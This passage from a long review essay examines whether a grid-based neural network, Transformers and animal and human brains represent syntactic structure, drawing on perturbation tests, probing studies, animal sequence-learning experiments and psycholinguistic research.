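The two regular languages are weak controls for a similar reason. Every stretch of a string of a's is also a string of a's. Every stretch of aabb, such as aab or bb, is also a run of a's followed by a run of b's, where either run may be empty. A perfect chart for either language would therefore have a mark in every cell and zero variance, so one would expect nearly uniform grids like those Wei found even from a network that filled in the chart perfectly. A correlation with a uniform chart is also undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. The controls compare languages with uniform charts to languages with varied ones, and this difference alone could explain the gap in variance.

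Flat arithmetic would be a better control because it is a regular language but its charts are still varied, with marks on 6 of 15 spans for id + id × id and a variance of 0.24. If a network trained only on flat expressions developed the same pattern as the main network, the pattern would not be a sign of hierarchical analysis. That would not be very surprising, because the main network already fails on ((id)).

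Another useful regular language consists of the strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's, which a two-state machine can recognise. Whether a span belongs to the language depends on every token in it, not just those at its ends. A grid that matched the chart for this language would show that its cells combine information from the whole span, even though the task requires only finite-state power.

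Nested strings can also distinguish the end-token rule from a chart. In (id) + (id), 12 spans begin with an id or an opening bracket and end with an id or a closing bracket. Only five of these are expressions: the two ids, the two bracketed ids and the whole string. The others include id ) + ( id, the illegal string that a network wrongly accepts if it only checks adjacent pairs and counts brackets. Over the upper half of the grid, the end-token rule has a correlation of 0.54 with the chart for this string, so a network that scored close to 1 would have to be doing more than applying that rule.

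Illegal flat strings would work too. In id + id id + id, for example, ten spans begin and end with an id, but only six are legal. Wei's browser demonstration, published with the paper, lets anyone build such strings and watch the grid settle. It includes the network with extra nested training, for which the paper does not give a correlation.

In id + id × id, the spans (0, 2) and (2, 4) both begin and end with an id, but only (2, 4) is a T. Correlating the grid with all the T marks would not isolate this difference. The four T spans are also E spans, so the end-token rule reaches a correlation of 0.74 with the T marks on the upper half without distinguishing T's from other E's. It is more useful to compare the E spans that are T's with those that are not.

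It would be surprising if a network made this distinction correctly, because its yes-or-no training does not favour the usual grammar over the exchanged one. A grid without T marks would not be wrong by the standards of that training. But it would mean that the grid at best identifies the stretches that could stand alone, and does not group the string into phrases as Wei's grammar does.

### Noise, resets, freezing and shuffling

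A correlation, however high, cannot show that the network's answers depend on the pattern. To test this, Wei changed the states of cells during a run and recorded the accuracy:

| Disturbance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the grid once, at one of steps 1 to 5 | 100% |
| Whole grid reset to zero once, at a step from 1 to 10 | 100% |
| States shuffled between cells once | 100% |
| States shuffled between cells at every step | 54.0% |
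| Random 30% of cells frozen | 98.7% |
| Random 50% of cells frozen | 92.3% |
| Random 70% of cells frozen | 84.7% |
| Random 90% of cells frozen | 60.3% |
| Upper half frozen | 85.3% |
| Lower half frozen | 100% |
| Diagonal frozen | 92.7% |

The reset is the least informative of these tests. Every run starts from zero and the network receives the tokens again at every step, so resetting the grid restarts the run. The network then goes through the same states as in an undisturbed run and must reach the same answer if it has enough steps left.

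The noise and the single shuffle show more, because they leave the grid in a state where runs don't normally start. The noise can be very strong, with a standard deviation of 1 when the states lie between 0 and 1. The network's answer evidently does not depend on a particular starting state. Wei describes the settled grid as an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance.

Wei also argues that this self-repair distinguishes the grid from CKY, because a numerical approximation of the algorithm would not recover from damage. Whether it would recover depends on how the algorithm is run. A program that fills in each cell only once cannot repair a mistake, but a triangle of cells that keep recomputing their entries, like the one with the rule for stray brackets, settles on the correct answer from any starting state. Cells that followed the end-token rule would recover in a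 single step. Any network that keeps recomputing a function of tokens it never loses should therefore repair itself.

Automata that grow pictures lack such a supply, and some lose the picture when they run for longer. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, compared thirty networks that had all learned to draw a flower or a heart. In training, ten always started from a single seed cell, ten also started from pictures they had drawn earlier, and ten did both and also practised on damaged pictures. After 96 steps, all thirty drew the target well. After 4,096 steps, eight of the ten seed-only networks had lost it, while all twenty networks trained in the other two ways still had it.

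The differences were even larger after damage. On average, networks trained on damaged pictures removed 85% of the resulting error for the flower and 99% for the heart. Those trained only on intact pictures hardly changed the error, and the seed-only networks increased it by 46%. The cells of these automata get no outside signal about what to draw, so they have to rebuild the picture from whatever is left of it. If every cell is dead, the grid stays empty. Wei's network always started from an empty grid in training and never encountered damage, yet it recovers completely, most likely because it receives a constant supply of tokens.

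The freezing tests give better evidence of where the computation takes place. A frozen cell stops updating, but Wei's paper does not specify when the freezing starts or which values the cells keep. It also does not specify whether the corner cell that gives the answer, which is part of the upper half, was frozen. If that cell had stayed at its starting value of zero, the network would have given the same answer to every string and been right only half the time, so the cell presumably kept updating.

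An active corner surrounded by frozen cells still receives the first three and the last three tokens. These six tokens cover the whole string if it is no longer than that, and they are enough to reveal many errors in longer strings. This can explain the 85.3% accuracy without the chart area, which Wei also attributes to simple heuristics. The cells of the chart area would then account for the remaining 15 percentage points.

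This changes how to interpret the random freezing tests. Wei concludes that most cells are redundant because the network still scores 84.7% with 70% of its cells frozen. But that is no better than its score without the whole chart area. If the network scores 85% without a working chart, then freezing half of the cells removes about half of the chart's contribution, and freezing 70% removes all of it. The 85% is not a firm lower limit, because accuracy drops to 60.3% when 90% of the cells are frozen.

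Freezing the lower half makes no difference, as one would expect if the network used the grid like a chart. But the corner is at the top right, so any signal taking a direct route there passes through the upper half. An error signal in the last column would produce the same contrast between the halves.

Freezing the diagonal lowers performance by 7.3 percentage points, even though the diagonal contains 9% of the cells in the grid for a string of 11 tokens. Freezing a random 30% of the grid lowers performance by 1.3 points. The cells on the diagonal stand for single tokens, which is where a chart begins, so this is the best evidence in the data that the network works outwards from short spans. Very short strings may have contributed to the effect, because the diagonal and the corner are the same cell in a string of one token.

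Shuffling the states at every step reduces accuracy to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wei infers that the network depends on the spatial arrangement of its states. This inference is correct if each shuffle came just before an update, because shuffling would not have affected a network whose cells did not interact. The result would then be the strongest evidence that the cells interact. It would also show that misplaced information does more harm than missing information, since freezing the entire upper half left accuracy at 85%.

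If each shuffle came after an update, however, the corner would have ended up with another cell's number, and almost any network would have failed. The paper does not give the order, which also affects Wei's result that 76% of the runs never settled. Moving the states of a varied grid around can be enough to prevent it from settling.

Updating the cells at random times would be a gentler way to disturb their coordination. Zuo and colleagues tested picture-growing networks and found that, in those that had learned their target, switching between simultaneous and random updates made little difference, whichever type of update the network had trained with. Wei reports no such test for the arithmetic grid.

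These disturbances are all indiscriminate, so they can show that a region or an arrangement matters, but not that a particular cell stands for a particular phrase. Testing that would require changing a single cell and predicting the effect from the grammar. In id + id × id, the usual grammar builds the whole expression from the first id and the span (2, 4), "id × id". If the corner used the chart as CKY does, holding (2, 4) at the value for "not an expression" should make the network reject the string, while doing the same to (0, 2), "id + id", should change nothing. Under the exchanged grammar, the effects would be reversed. The test would therefore show both whether the network uses phrases and which grammar they belong to.

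### A Transformer without a chart

Wei's largest Transformer is as accurate as the grid on flat strings of up to 1,000 tokens, and Wei examined its attention to find out whether the two work in a similar way. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens' vectors, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes.

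Nearly all of the Transformer's attention weight goes to a few positions close to the start of the string, a pattern known as an attention sink. If it had learned to work locally, most of the weight would go to nearby tokens. Wei also calculated the average distance over which tokens attend, as a fraction of the string's length, and found values between 0.28 and 0.38. The value would be about 0 if every token attended only to itself and about 0.33 if attention were spread evenly.

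Wei concludes that the two networks reach the same accuracy by different means, and that "only one produces Proto-CKY". The first claim is well supported, because the Transformer clearly does not work through local exchange. Wei's description of what it does instead is less convincing, because the attention pattern does not explain the correct answers. According to Wei, every token sends its information to the sinks and reads an answer back. But in attention, information flows only from a token to the tokens that attend to it. If the sinks at the start of the string also attend mainly to one another, they receive little information about the rest of it. To reject a string with a forbidden pair at position 700, the network must get information about that pair some other way, perhaps through the many small attention weights that look negligible in a picture.

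It also does not show that the Transformer lacks internal organisation. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small Transformers that predict the next symbol in strings with two kinds of bracket, nested up to four levels deep. Most of the networks lacked the stack-like attention pattern one might expect, in which a closing bracket attends to its matching opening bracket, although all of them chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had attention patterns that differed from one another almost as much as randomly generated patterns do.

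Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer Transformer with completely uniform attention can generate such strings at any length, up to a fixed nesting depth. The first layer labels each bracket with its kind and depth. The second adds up the contributions of all the brackets so far, and those of an opening bracket and its partner cancel out. After `( [ ]`, only the round bracket's contribution remains, and it determines which closing bracket is allowed next. This network keeps track of exactly the brackets that a stack would hold, but nobody could see this from its attention weights.

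The proof also suggested measuring instead how well the contributions of matching brackets cancel out in a trained network. Networks with better cancellation did better on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the length of their training strings. When Wen and colleagues added a training term that rewarded this cancellation, accuracy on the long strings improved. A property of the internal states therefore helped to predict success on untested strings, as the criterion of internal organisation should if it is treated as evidence. The property came from an analysis of what the task requires, and it does not resemble a chart.

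It is therefore still unknown whether Wei's Transformer meets the criterion. Its states belong to single tokens, so there is no grid of pairs to compare with a chart, and Wei examined only its attention weights, not its state vectors. Until someone measures those vectors, we can say only that the Transformer does not display its organisation as a CKY chart. The criterion as Wei words it requires alignment with grammatical structure, which could take other forms.

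### Phrases in the vectors of other small networks

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for grammatical structure in a Transformer's vectors. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model OpenAI released in 2019, on strings from artificial context-free grammars. The grammars have seven levels of categories, and the hardest use only three symbols in strings of up to 729 tokens. The same short sequence can belong to different categories in different places, so local clues, including the end tokens, don't determine the structure. The networks learned only to predict the next token, without being given any syntax trees.

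The researchers then trained probes, small models that read a property off the network's states, to name the phrases that each token belongs to at every level of the tree. The probes were linear, so they could only compute weighted sums of the network's numbers. For the hardest grammar, they were right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the level, with trained networks that encode the relative positions of tokens, and 45% to 71% of the time with an untrained network. That baseline is high because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the tokens, and a probe's accuracy up to that level may have nothing to do with training.

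Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the vectors of a phrase's last token and its immediate neighbours are enough to identify the phrase's category. The network thus stores the category where the phrase ends, much as a chart parser stores it in the cell for the span. The attention weights are consistent with this. After the researchers subtracted the average weight for each distance between tokens, the ends of phrases attended most strongly to the ends of adjacent phrases. A parser needs this connection to combine two neighbouring phrases into a larger one.

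They take this as evidence that the network uses a method like dynamic programming, the technique behind CKY, in which a program solves small subproblems and stores the results for use in larger ones. They do not say that it runs CKY itself. Such an algorithm can work through its subproblems in a vast number of orders, but whatever the order, it needs only the entries that belong to the final tree. Looking for those entries is therefore a fairer test than looking for a complete chart. A successful probe still shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use all of it.

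Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a Transformer whose attention was fixed in advance, with each head averaging over a window of earlier tokens, so its attention weights could not reflect the grammar. The probes still identified the phrases in its vectors 93% to 100% of the time, as accurately as in the best of the other networks. This result bears on Wei's Transformer because it shows that a Transformer can represent phrases without any sign of them in its attention weights.

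A later proof shows that the mechanism they describe is possible in principle. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a Transformer in which individual neurons hold the entries of a parsing table. Each entry records whether a certain category covers the span from one token to another. Attention heads collect the smaller phrases, and each layer uses them to compute the next larger ones. Like the proofs about cellular automata, this one doesn't show whether training produces such weights.

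Evidence also suggests that Transformers can produce good parses without carrying out CKY. *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) trained Transformers to output the parse that CKY would find. The system labels each span separately, using half of the first token's vector and half of the last token's. This method can also be used to read a chart off a network that has no grid. The two vectors already contain information from the whole sentence, whereas the cells in Wei's grid receive only the bare tokens.

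On a standard collection of English sentences, the system scored 95.6 out of 100, slightly more than a comparable parser that runs CKY, and it was about twice as fast. The researchers did not conclude that it had learned the algorithm, since it might have learned to predict typical trees. They therefore turned to randomly generated grammars, for which CKY can always find the most probable tree. All the grammars had 20 categories, but they differed in the number of rules, and more rules make sentences more ambiguous:

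| Rules | Score of the standard Transformer | Score of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| 400 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| 800 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

The researchers had added training sentences until the results stopped improving, at about 200,000, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the decline. CKY remains correct when sentences are ambiguous, because it compares all possible analyses. Khalighinejad and colleagues infer that the Transformers were doing something other than CKY, which worked well as long as most sentences had one obvious structure.

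Wei's arithmetic grammar cannot provide a test of this kind, because it allows only one tree for each string. In the best variant, all layers share the same weights, so it applies one update rule repeatedly, as a cellular automaton does. With 800 rules, sharing the weights alone raised the score from 74.8 to 79.9.

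## Evidence from animals and people

Anyone can stop Wei's grid between two steps and read every number in it, but researchers who study animals and people mostly see only behaviour. For two decades they have argued over how much they can infer from correct answers about the processing behind them. Much of the argument concerns expressive power and one small language, the strings of n A's followed by n B's.

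### Tamarins listening to two voices

Fitch and Hauser (2004) played strings of syllables to cotton-top tamarins, a South American monkey. A woman spoke the A syllables and a man spoke the B syllables. Ten tamarins heard strings in which the voices alternated, ABAB or ABABAB, a pattern that a finite-state machine can check at any length. Ten others heard AABB or AAABBB, from the language that no such machine can recognise. Each group heard 60 different strings, repeated for 20 minutes in the evening. The next morning every monkey heard eight new strings, four of each pattern, and the researchers noted whether it turned towards the loudspeaker. A monkey that had learned its pattern should react more often to strings that broke it.

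The monkeys accustomed to alternating voices looked in response to 72% of the violations and 34% of the strings that fitted the pattern. The others looked in response to 29% and 31%, so they showed no sign of having learned anything. Undergraduates who heard the same recordings for less than three minutes correctly judged 93% of the strings for the alternating pattern and 85% for the other one. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins cannot process a simple phrase structure.

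They did not claim that the students' success proved they had mastered the more powerful grammar, since a finite-state machine can imitate any limited sample of its strings. They thought failure was easier to interpret. But the test contained no strings with unequal numbers, such as AAABB, so a listener could pass it by noticing how often the voice changed (once in AABB and AAABBB, three times in ABAB and five times in ABABAB), which a machine with a handful of states can do. The tamarins therefore failed a test that required only finite-state power, so the lack of a stack cannot explain their failure.

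The tamarins could hear the difference, because the other group told the same strings apart. One suggestion is that a run of one voice followed by a run of another sounds more like natural speech, and so attracts a monkey's attention even when the pattern is familiar. *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans* points out that tamarins have few calls and learn little of their vocal behaviour, and that they heard another species' sounds without training.

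### Starlings and finches

Timothy Gentner and colleagues avoided these problems in 2006 by testing European starlings, songbirds that learn a large repertoire, on units of starling song. They also rewarded the birds for correct responses over many thousands of trials. Nine of eleven starlings learned to tell AABB from ABAB. Fitch and Friederici explain what further tests such a result needs, because several simpler strategies also accept every AABB:

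| Strategy | Where it goes wrong | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise the training patterns | Rejects AAAABBBB | Longer strings |
| Accept any A's followed by any B's | Accepts AAABB | Unequal numbers |
| Accept any mixture of A's and B's | Accepts ABBA | Other orders |

The starlings passed the tests with longer strings and with unequal numbers of A's and B's. Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues then trained zebra finches in a similar way and raised another objection. Different birds may use different simple rules, so that the group average suggests a grammar that no single bird has learned. They argued that this could explain the starlings' results as well as their own, and Fitch and Friederici consider the question open. In a later experiment, Bengalese finches called more in response to certain new strings, but the researchers apparently never tested unequal numbers, so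 the birds may have accepted any number of A's followed by any number of B's.

A bird might also count the A's and compare the total with the number of B's. Many vertebrates can count exactly up to four or five, and the experiments used no longer runs than that. Fitch and Friederici would still find this impressive because it requires more than finite-state power, but it does so only if the count has no upper limit, and a small finite-state machine can count to four.

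In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) doubt that such experiments reveal rules. In another zebra finch study they discuss, the birds learned to respond to ABA and BAB and to ignore AAB, ABB, BAA and BBA. If they had learned that the first and last sounds must match, they should have responded to ABBA and BAAB, but they mostly ignored these and responded to ABAB and BABA. The researchers suspected that the birds were listening for the same sound twice in a row. According to Lind and Jon-And, each sound leaves a memory trace that soon fades, so the last few sounds influence the response most. ABBA ends in BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which had brought a reward. A string such as AABAB could distinguish the two explanations because it contains a repeat but ends in BAB.

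### Brackets on a touchscreen

Perfect judgement of AABB strings would not show nesting, because nothing in the strings determines which A belongs with which B. In "the cat the dog chased ran", "the dog" belongs with "chased" and "the cat" with "ran". Fitch and Friederici describe two early experiments in which the syllables came in fixed pairs, but people who had learned the overall pattern failed to notice when the pairs were scrambled. People in later studies learned either nested or crossed pairs with suitable training.

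Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, showed participants four brackets at random places on a screen, which they had to touch in a certain order. The brackets' shapes showed which ones belonged together. After learning `{ ( ) }` and `{ [ ] }`, participants saw `( )` and `[ ]` together for the first time, and any order earned a reward. Someone who had learned only that both opening brackets come first would produce the nested order `( [ ] )` and the crossed order `( [ ) ]` equally often. Someone who relied on which brackets had followed each other in training would produce `( ) [ ]`.

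Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, repeated the experiment with two carrion crows. There are 24 possible orders, of which two are nested, so guessing would produce a nested order about 8% of the time:

| Participants | Trials | Nested | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 240 | 224 | 16 at most |
| Tsimane' adults (Bolivia) | 251 | 157 | 56 |
| US children aged 3 to 5 | 500 | 217 | 84 |
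| Two crows | 212 | 80 | 38 |
| Three rhesus monkeys | 180 | 47 | 50 |

The monkeys thus showed no preference for nesting at first. After learning two more lists, they produced 49 nested and 19 crossed orders in 200 trials, although one of the three monkeys preferred `( ) [ ]`. Ferrigno and colleagues then tested them on brackets they had never seen. One monkey, Beyoncé, produced 34 nested and 16 crossed orders, while the other two produced about equal numbers of each. The evidence that a monkey can apply a nested pattern to new material rests mainly on one animal, though the researchers regard it as proof.

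Arnaud Rey, a psychologist at the French National Center for Scientific Research, told Scientific American that the border around the closing brackets was a weakness in both studies. Lind and Jon-And describe how an animal could use the border to produce `( [ ] )` without remembering the first bracket. Since bordered symbols never came first in training, the animal learns to leave them until later. It touches one opening bracket, then the other, then the closing bracket that followed the second one in training, and finally whatever is left. Baboons behaved similarly in an experiment of Rey's, described in *Structured Sequence Learning*. They had learned pairs of symbols, and after seeing the first members of two pairs, they usually chose the partner of the more recent one first.

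The monkeys could not use part of this strategy on brackets that were new to them, because they could not have learned beforehand which symbol followed which. They could still have paired the brackets by sight, because the shapes matched.

With only two pairs, the last touch is forced. Three pairs make a better test because two closing brackets remain after the innermost pair is complete. Liao and colleagues ran this version too, and the crows produced a fully nested order in 579 of 1,343 trials (43%), compared with less than 1% expected from guessing. When the brackets kept their training positions, 65% of the orders were nested, but remembered positions could explain this. When two pairs from the same position appeared together, 31% were nested, which the researchers consider compelling evidence of a recursive strategy. That figure alone is not compelling, because an animal that followed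 the simpler strategy without slips would get the last two brackets right half the time by luck. To support a recursive strategy, the nested orders would have to clearly outnumber those in which the crow closed the innermost pair correctly but then took the other two in the wrong order.

### How people produce nested sequences

If critics of the animal studies are right that a nested order does not require a stack, the same may be true of people. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, had people touch shapes in sequence and looked for signs of a stack in the time between touches. The 100 participants saw blue and red shapes in matching pairs. Half had to touch the blue shapes in any order and then their red matches in reverse order, which gives a nested sequence. The other half had to touch the red matches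 in the same order as the blue shapes, which gives a crossed sequence. The sequences grew from four items to six and then eight, and at least some participants extended the pattern to the longer sequences without correction.

A stack makes the reverse order easy because the item needed next is always on top, so the touches should be evenly spaced. The researchers compared this with a queue, a list that one can enter only from the front. To reverse A, B, C, D with a queue, a person has to step through the whole list to reach D, start again to reach C, and so on. Each search is shorter than the last, so the touches should speed up. In nested sequences of eight items, the gap did shrink, by about 186 milliseconds from one touch to the next, compared with about 82 in crossed sequences. Nested sequences were also harder to learn and slower to produce. The researchers concluded that people had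 used a queue for both kinds of sequence.

These sequences lack much of what sentences have. In "the cat the dog chased ran", for example, the inner clause also describes the cat. The study therefore does not show that people read sentences with a queue, but it does show that they can produce correct nested output at new lengths with a memory that apparently works differently from the stack the grammar suggests. It would be odd to say that they had failed to grasp the pattern. Internal organisation may therefore be quite unlike the textbook machine for a language, and response times can give some evidence about it without direct inspection.

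### A yardstick for finite brains

The greater difficulty of nesting fits poorly with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks nested sequences of unlimited length as less complex than crossed ones. Ferrigno and colleagues cite a similar result for natural language. German often nests the verbs at the end of a clause, while Dutch crosses them, and Dutch speakers understood their sentences more easily than German speakers understood equivalent ones.

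Karl Magnus Petersson, Vasiliki Folia and Peter Hagoort argued in 2012 that the Chomsky hierarchy is not directly relevant to brains. Its lower levels differ only when memory can grow without limit. A brain's memory is finite, so a finite-state machine could in principle match everything a brain does. Petersson and colleagues also scanned 32 Dutch students who had learned a finite-state grammar from examples. The artificial-grammar task activated part of Broca's region, in the left frontal lobe, which was also active when the same students processed the syntax of natural sentences. The researchers concluded that this region combines elements of structured sequences, whether or not the sequences are nested. Other scanning studies suggest that the brain processes AABB patterns differently from ABAB patterns, though Fitch and Friederici call these studies contentious.

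The usual reply is that a theory of competence sets memory limits aside. Fitch and Friederici give this reply some empirical content by proposing a stack of limited depth. Like people, a machine with such a stack handles long-distance dependencies well but repeated nesting badly. In one of their examples, 15 words separate the subject "woman" from its verb "seems", yet an attentive English speaker would notice if the verb were "seem". A stack would need to hold only one item until the verb arrived.

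Fitch and Friederici also repeat the psycholinguist Willem Levelt's argument that a model that predicts each word from the previous 15 would need more than a billion parameters, far too many for a child to learn. This argument applies to models that look back over a fixed number of words, but not to finite-state machines in general. A finite-state machine can store whether the subject is singular or plural across any distance by staying in one of two sets of states, and Fitch and Friederici themselves show a machine that links two symbols with any number of others between them.

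A stack with a maximum depth is itself a finite-state machine, so Petersson and colleagues are right that the hierarchy cannot separate the two. They differ in how their states are organised. With two kinds of bracket, a stack needs only one more slot to handle an extra level of nesting, and the old rules still apply. A machine with an unstructured list of states needs about twice as many states, each with its own instructions. For finite systems, the dispute over expressive power therefore becomes one about how the system is organised internally and how well it extends what it has learned.

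### Where human parsing breaks down

Wei defends a definition that does not require perfection by noting that people struggle with garden-path sentences and deep nesting. Wei also classes both the network and the human ability as physical processes that fall short of a mathematical ideal. But the two kinds of human error differ, and neither closely resembles the main network's failure on ((id)).

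Readers go wrong on "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb. If the sentence begins "The horse that was raced past the barn", the difficulty disappears. Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner recorded eye movements in 1982 and found that readers slow down at the word that contradicts their first analysis, and often look back. The wrong analysis can also persist. In 2001 Kiel Christianson and colleagues reported that many people who had read "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" later agreed that Anna had dressed the baby. These mistakes are good evidence that readers build phrases, because they come from grouping the words wrongly. Wei's arithmetic cannot produce similar mistakes, since each expression has only one tree and the grid receives all its tokens at every step.

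Centre embedding looks more like the network's problem. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, report that without special training, people's comprehension breaks down beyond one level of nested relative clauses. "The dog that the cat chased ran away" is manageable, but "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" is not. Length and meaning don't explain the difficulty, because "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" describes the same events and is easy to follow. The main network also handles depth 1 and fails at depth 2.

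There are several competing explanations of why such sentences are hard. One theory counts the new people, things and events that come between a word and the words it must connect with. In the difficult sentence this gives a difficulty score of 3 at "bit", 7 at "chased" and 5 at "ran", so the theory predicts that comprehension will break down at the middle verb. Another attributes the difficulty to interference between similar items in memory, and correctly predicts that relative clauses become easier if one of the subjects is a pronoun. A third is that such sentences are rare and therefore unexpected. Lakretz and colleagues derive a fourth from neural language models, in which only a few units carry information about whether a subject is singular or plural across a long gap.

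On either memory account, the likeness to the network is superficial. A reader of the difficult sentence has to keep three nouns apart and match each with its verb, whereas ((id)) requires only counting to two. People who can read arithmetic have no trouble with ((7)). Human errors also tend to be the opposite of the network's. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English speakers rated certain doubly nested sentences about as acceptable with the middle verb missing as with all their verbs. That is more like accepting "((id)", which leaves one bracket open, than rejecting ((id)).

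The account based on rarity makes the network and people look more alike, because nested expressions were rare in the network's training and extra practice moved its limit. *The language faculty that wasn't* similarly argues that people learn recursive constructions one at a time, through general abilities for learning sequences, without a recursive rule in the grammar. But this view would not help Wei much. If people learn each nested construction separately, their limit is not a minor flaw in a general ability, and comparing the network with them does not show that the network has such an ability. The network with extra nested training, which reached depth 10, supports Wei's case better than the comparison with human error does.

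### Phrases in brain recordings

Wei notes that internal organisation is hard to check in living brains, but researchers have tried. In 2016 Nai Ding and colleagues played listeners Chinese sentences of four one-syllable words, with no pauses or changes of tone to mark the phrases. The first two words formed one phrase and the last two another, as in "old dogs chase cats". Syllables came four times a second, phrases twice and sentences once. Magnetic recordings showed brain activity at all three rates in Chinese speakers but only at the syllable rate in listeners who knew no Chinese, so the slower rhythms came from knowledge of the language.

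Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang showed in 2018 that knowledge of single words could be enough to produce peaks at the phrase and sentence rates. If every sentence has the form adjective, noun, verb, noun, a noun arrives twice a second and a verb once a second. Their model represented each word by a list of numbers based on how the word is used in text. It never combined words into phrases, but it still produced both peaks. The correlation between Wei's grid and the chart for flat arithmetic has the same weakness, because the two end tokens alone determine which spans are expressions.

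Chia-Wen Lo and colleagues tested the explanation in 2022 by reversing the words within each phrase, as if "old dogs chase cats" became "dogs old cats chase". Nouns and verbs still came at regular intervals, so a word-level model predicts the same slow rhythms. In recordings from 31 Mandarin speakers, the rhythms appeared for normal sentences but not for reversed ones. This counts against the purely word-level account, although the reversed strings also make less sense and are harder to predict.

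Matthew Nelson and colleagues (2017) recorded activity from electrodes in the brains of patients who were reading sentences word by word. In many language areas, high-frequency activity rose with each word and dropped when several words could be joined into a phrase. At most of these sites, a model that counts the words and phrases still waiting to be joined fitted the activity better than models based on how predictable each word was. The signal therefore tracks a property of the parse tree, much as a bracket counter tracks nesting depth. The recordings don't show which words the brain has grouped together or, because the researchers didn't alter the activity, whether comprehension depends on it.

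The brain may not represent phrases as discrete marks. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues from what is known about neurons that some neural representations mirror part of the structure of language, but that the brain does not encode them digitally and uses much besides syntax to process them. This fits Wei's expectation that syntax in a physical system will not consist of symbols. It also makes the criterion harder to apply, because a brain could have the right organisation and still match a chart of yes-or-no entries poorly.

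### Parsers that assemble themselves

Some models of human parsing explain sentence structure through interaction between small parts, without a central program that decides the order of steps. In the model that Theo Vosse and Gerard Kempen published in 2000, each word brings a small piece of tree. A verb's piece, for example, has places for a subject and an object. As the words arrive, the model forms tentative links of varying strength between pieces that could fit together. Links that cannot belong to the same tree weaken one another until one set wins. This competition can fail or settle on the wrong tree, and Vosse and Kempen used it to simulate the difficulty of double centre embedding and ambiguous sentences.

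Whitney Tabor developed a similar idea of self-organised parsing and, with Bruno Galantucci and Daniel Richardson, found evidence for it in 2004. They asked people to read sentences such as "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", which means that someone tossed the player a frisbee. The last five words could be a sentence of their own, but here "the player" already belongs with "smiled at". A parser that builds only analyses consistent with all the preceding words should never build that one. Yet readers had more trouble with "tossed" than with "thrown", which does not allow the misleading reading. One would expect this result, called the local-coherence effect, if neighbouring pieces start to combine before the rest of the sentence can prevent it.

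A CKY chart also contains phrases that the final tree does not use. But Roger Levy and colleagues proposed another explanation for the effect. Readers may be unsure whether they saw "at" or a similar word, such as "as" or "and", that would make the misleading reading grammatical. In 2009 they found that readers had less difficulty when "toward", which is harder to confuse with other words, replaced "at".

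Neither model is local in Wei's sense. A piece can link with any suitable piece, however far away its word is, so the number of possible connections grows with the length of the sentence. Vosse and Kempen's model does better than Wei's grid on internal organisation in one respect, because when it succeeds, its final state is a parse tree that shows which words it has grouped. This match is expected, since the designers supplied the pieces of tree. Wei requires the organisation to form "spontaneously", but in this model only the choice and assembly of the pieces are spontaneous. If "spontaneously" also rules out pieces supplied in advance, the model fails the criterion because of where its structure came from, even on sentences it parses perfectly.

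## Evidence from large language models

Large language models write long stretches of grammatical prose, as people do, but anyone with a model's weights can read its internal states or change them during a run. Attention also lets positions that are not neighbours interact directly, which the grid does not allow. If these models process syntax, local interaction is not necessary for it. Otherwise, a network can produce grammatical prose without processing syntax.

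Much of the recent debate took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes a long "target article" together with commentaries and a reply. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models have learned a substantial part of grammatical structure. They call this a middle position because they think linguists can learn from the models but still need their own theories.

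Their opponents' case goes back to 1957, when Noam Chomsky argued that grammar cannot consist of statistics. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he expected any statistical model to treat both as equally remote from English. Language models are statistical in this sense. They compute a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The dispute is whether a system that learns to do this also learns grammar.

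### Sentences that differ in one word

A sentence's probability depends on its length, its plausibility and how common its words are, as well as on its grammar, so one cannot test a model's grammar simply by checking that grammatical sentences are more probable than ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, a 2019 model, which assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

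Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect. For example, they give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The context is the same for both verbs, so plausibility cannot explain a difference. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Because one verb may be more common overall, the researchers also test sentences with a singular subject. GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular one. People get about 85% of sentences of this type right.

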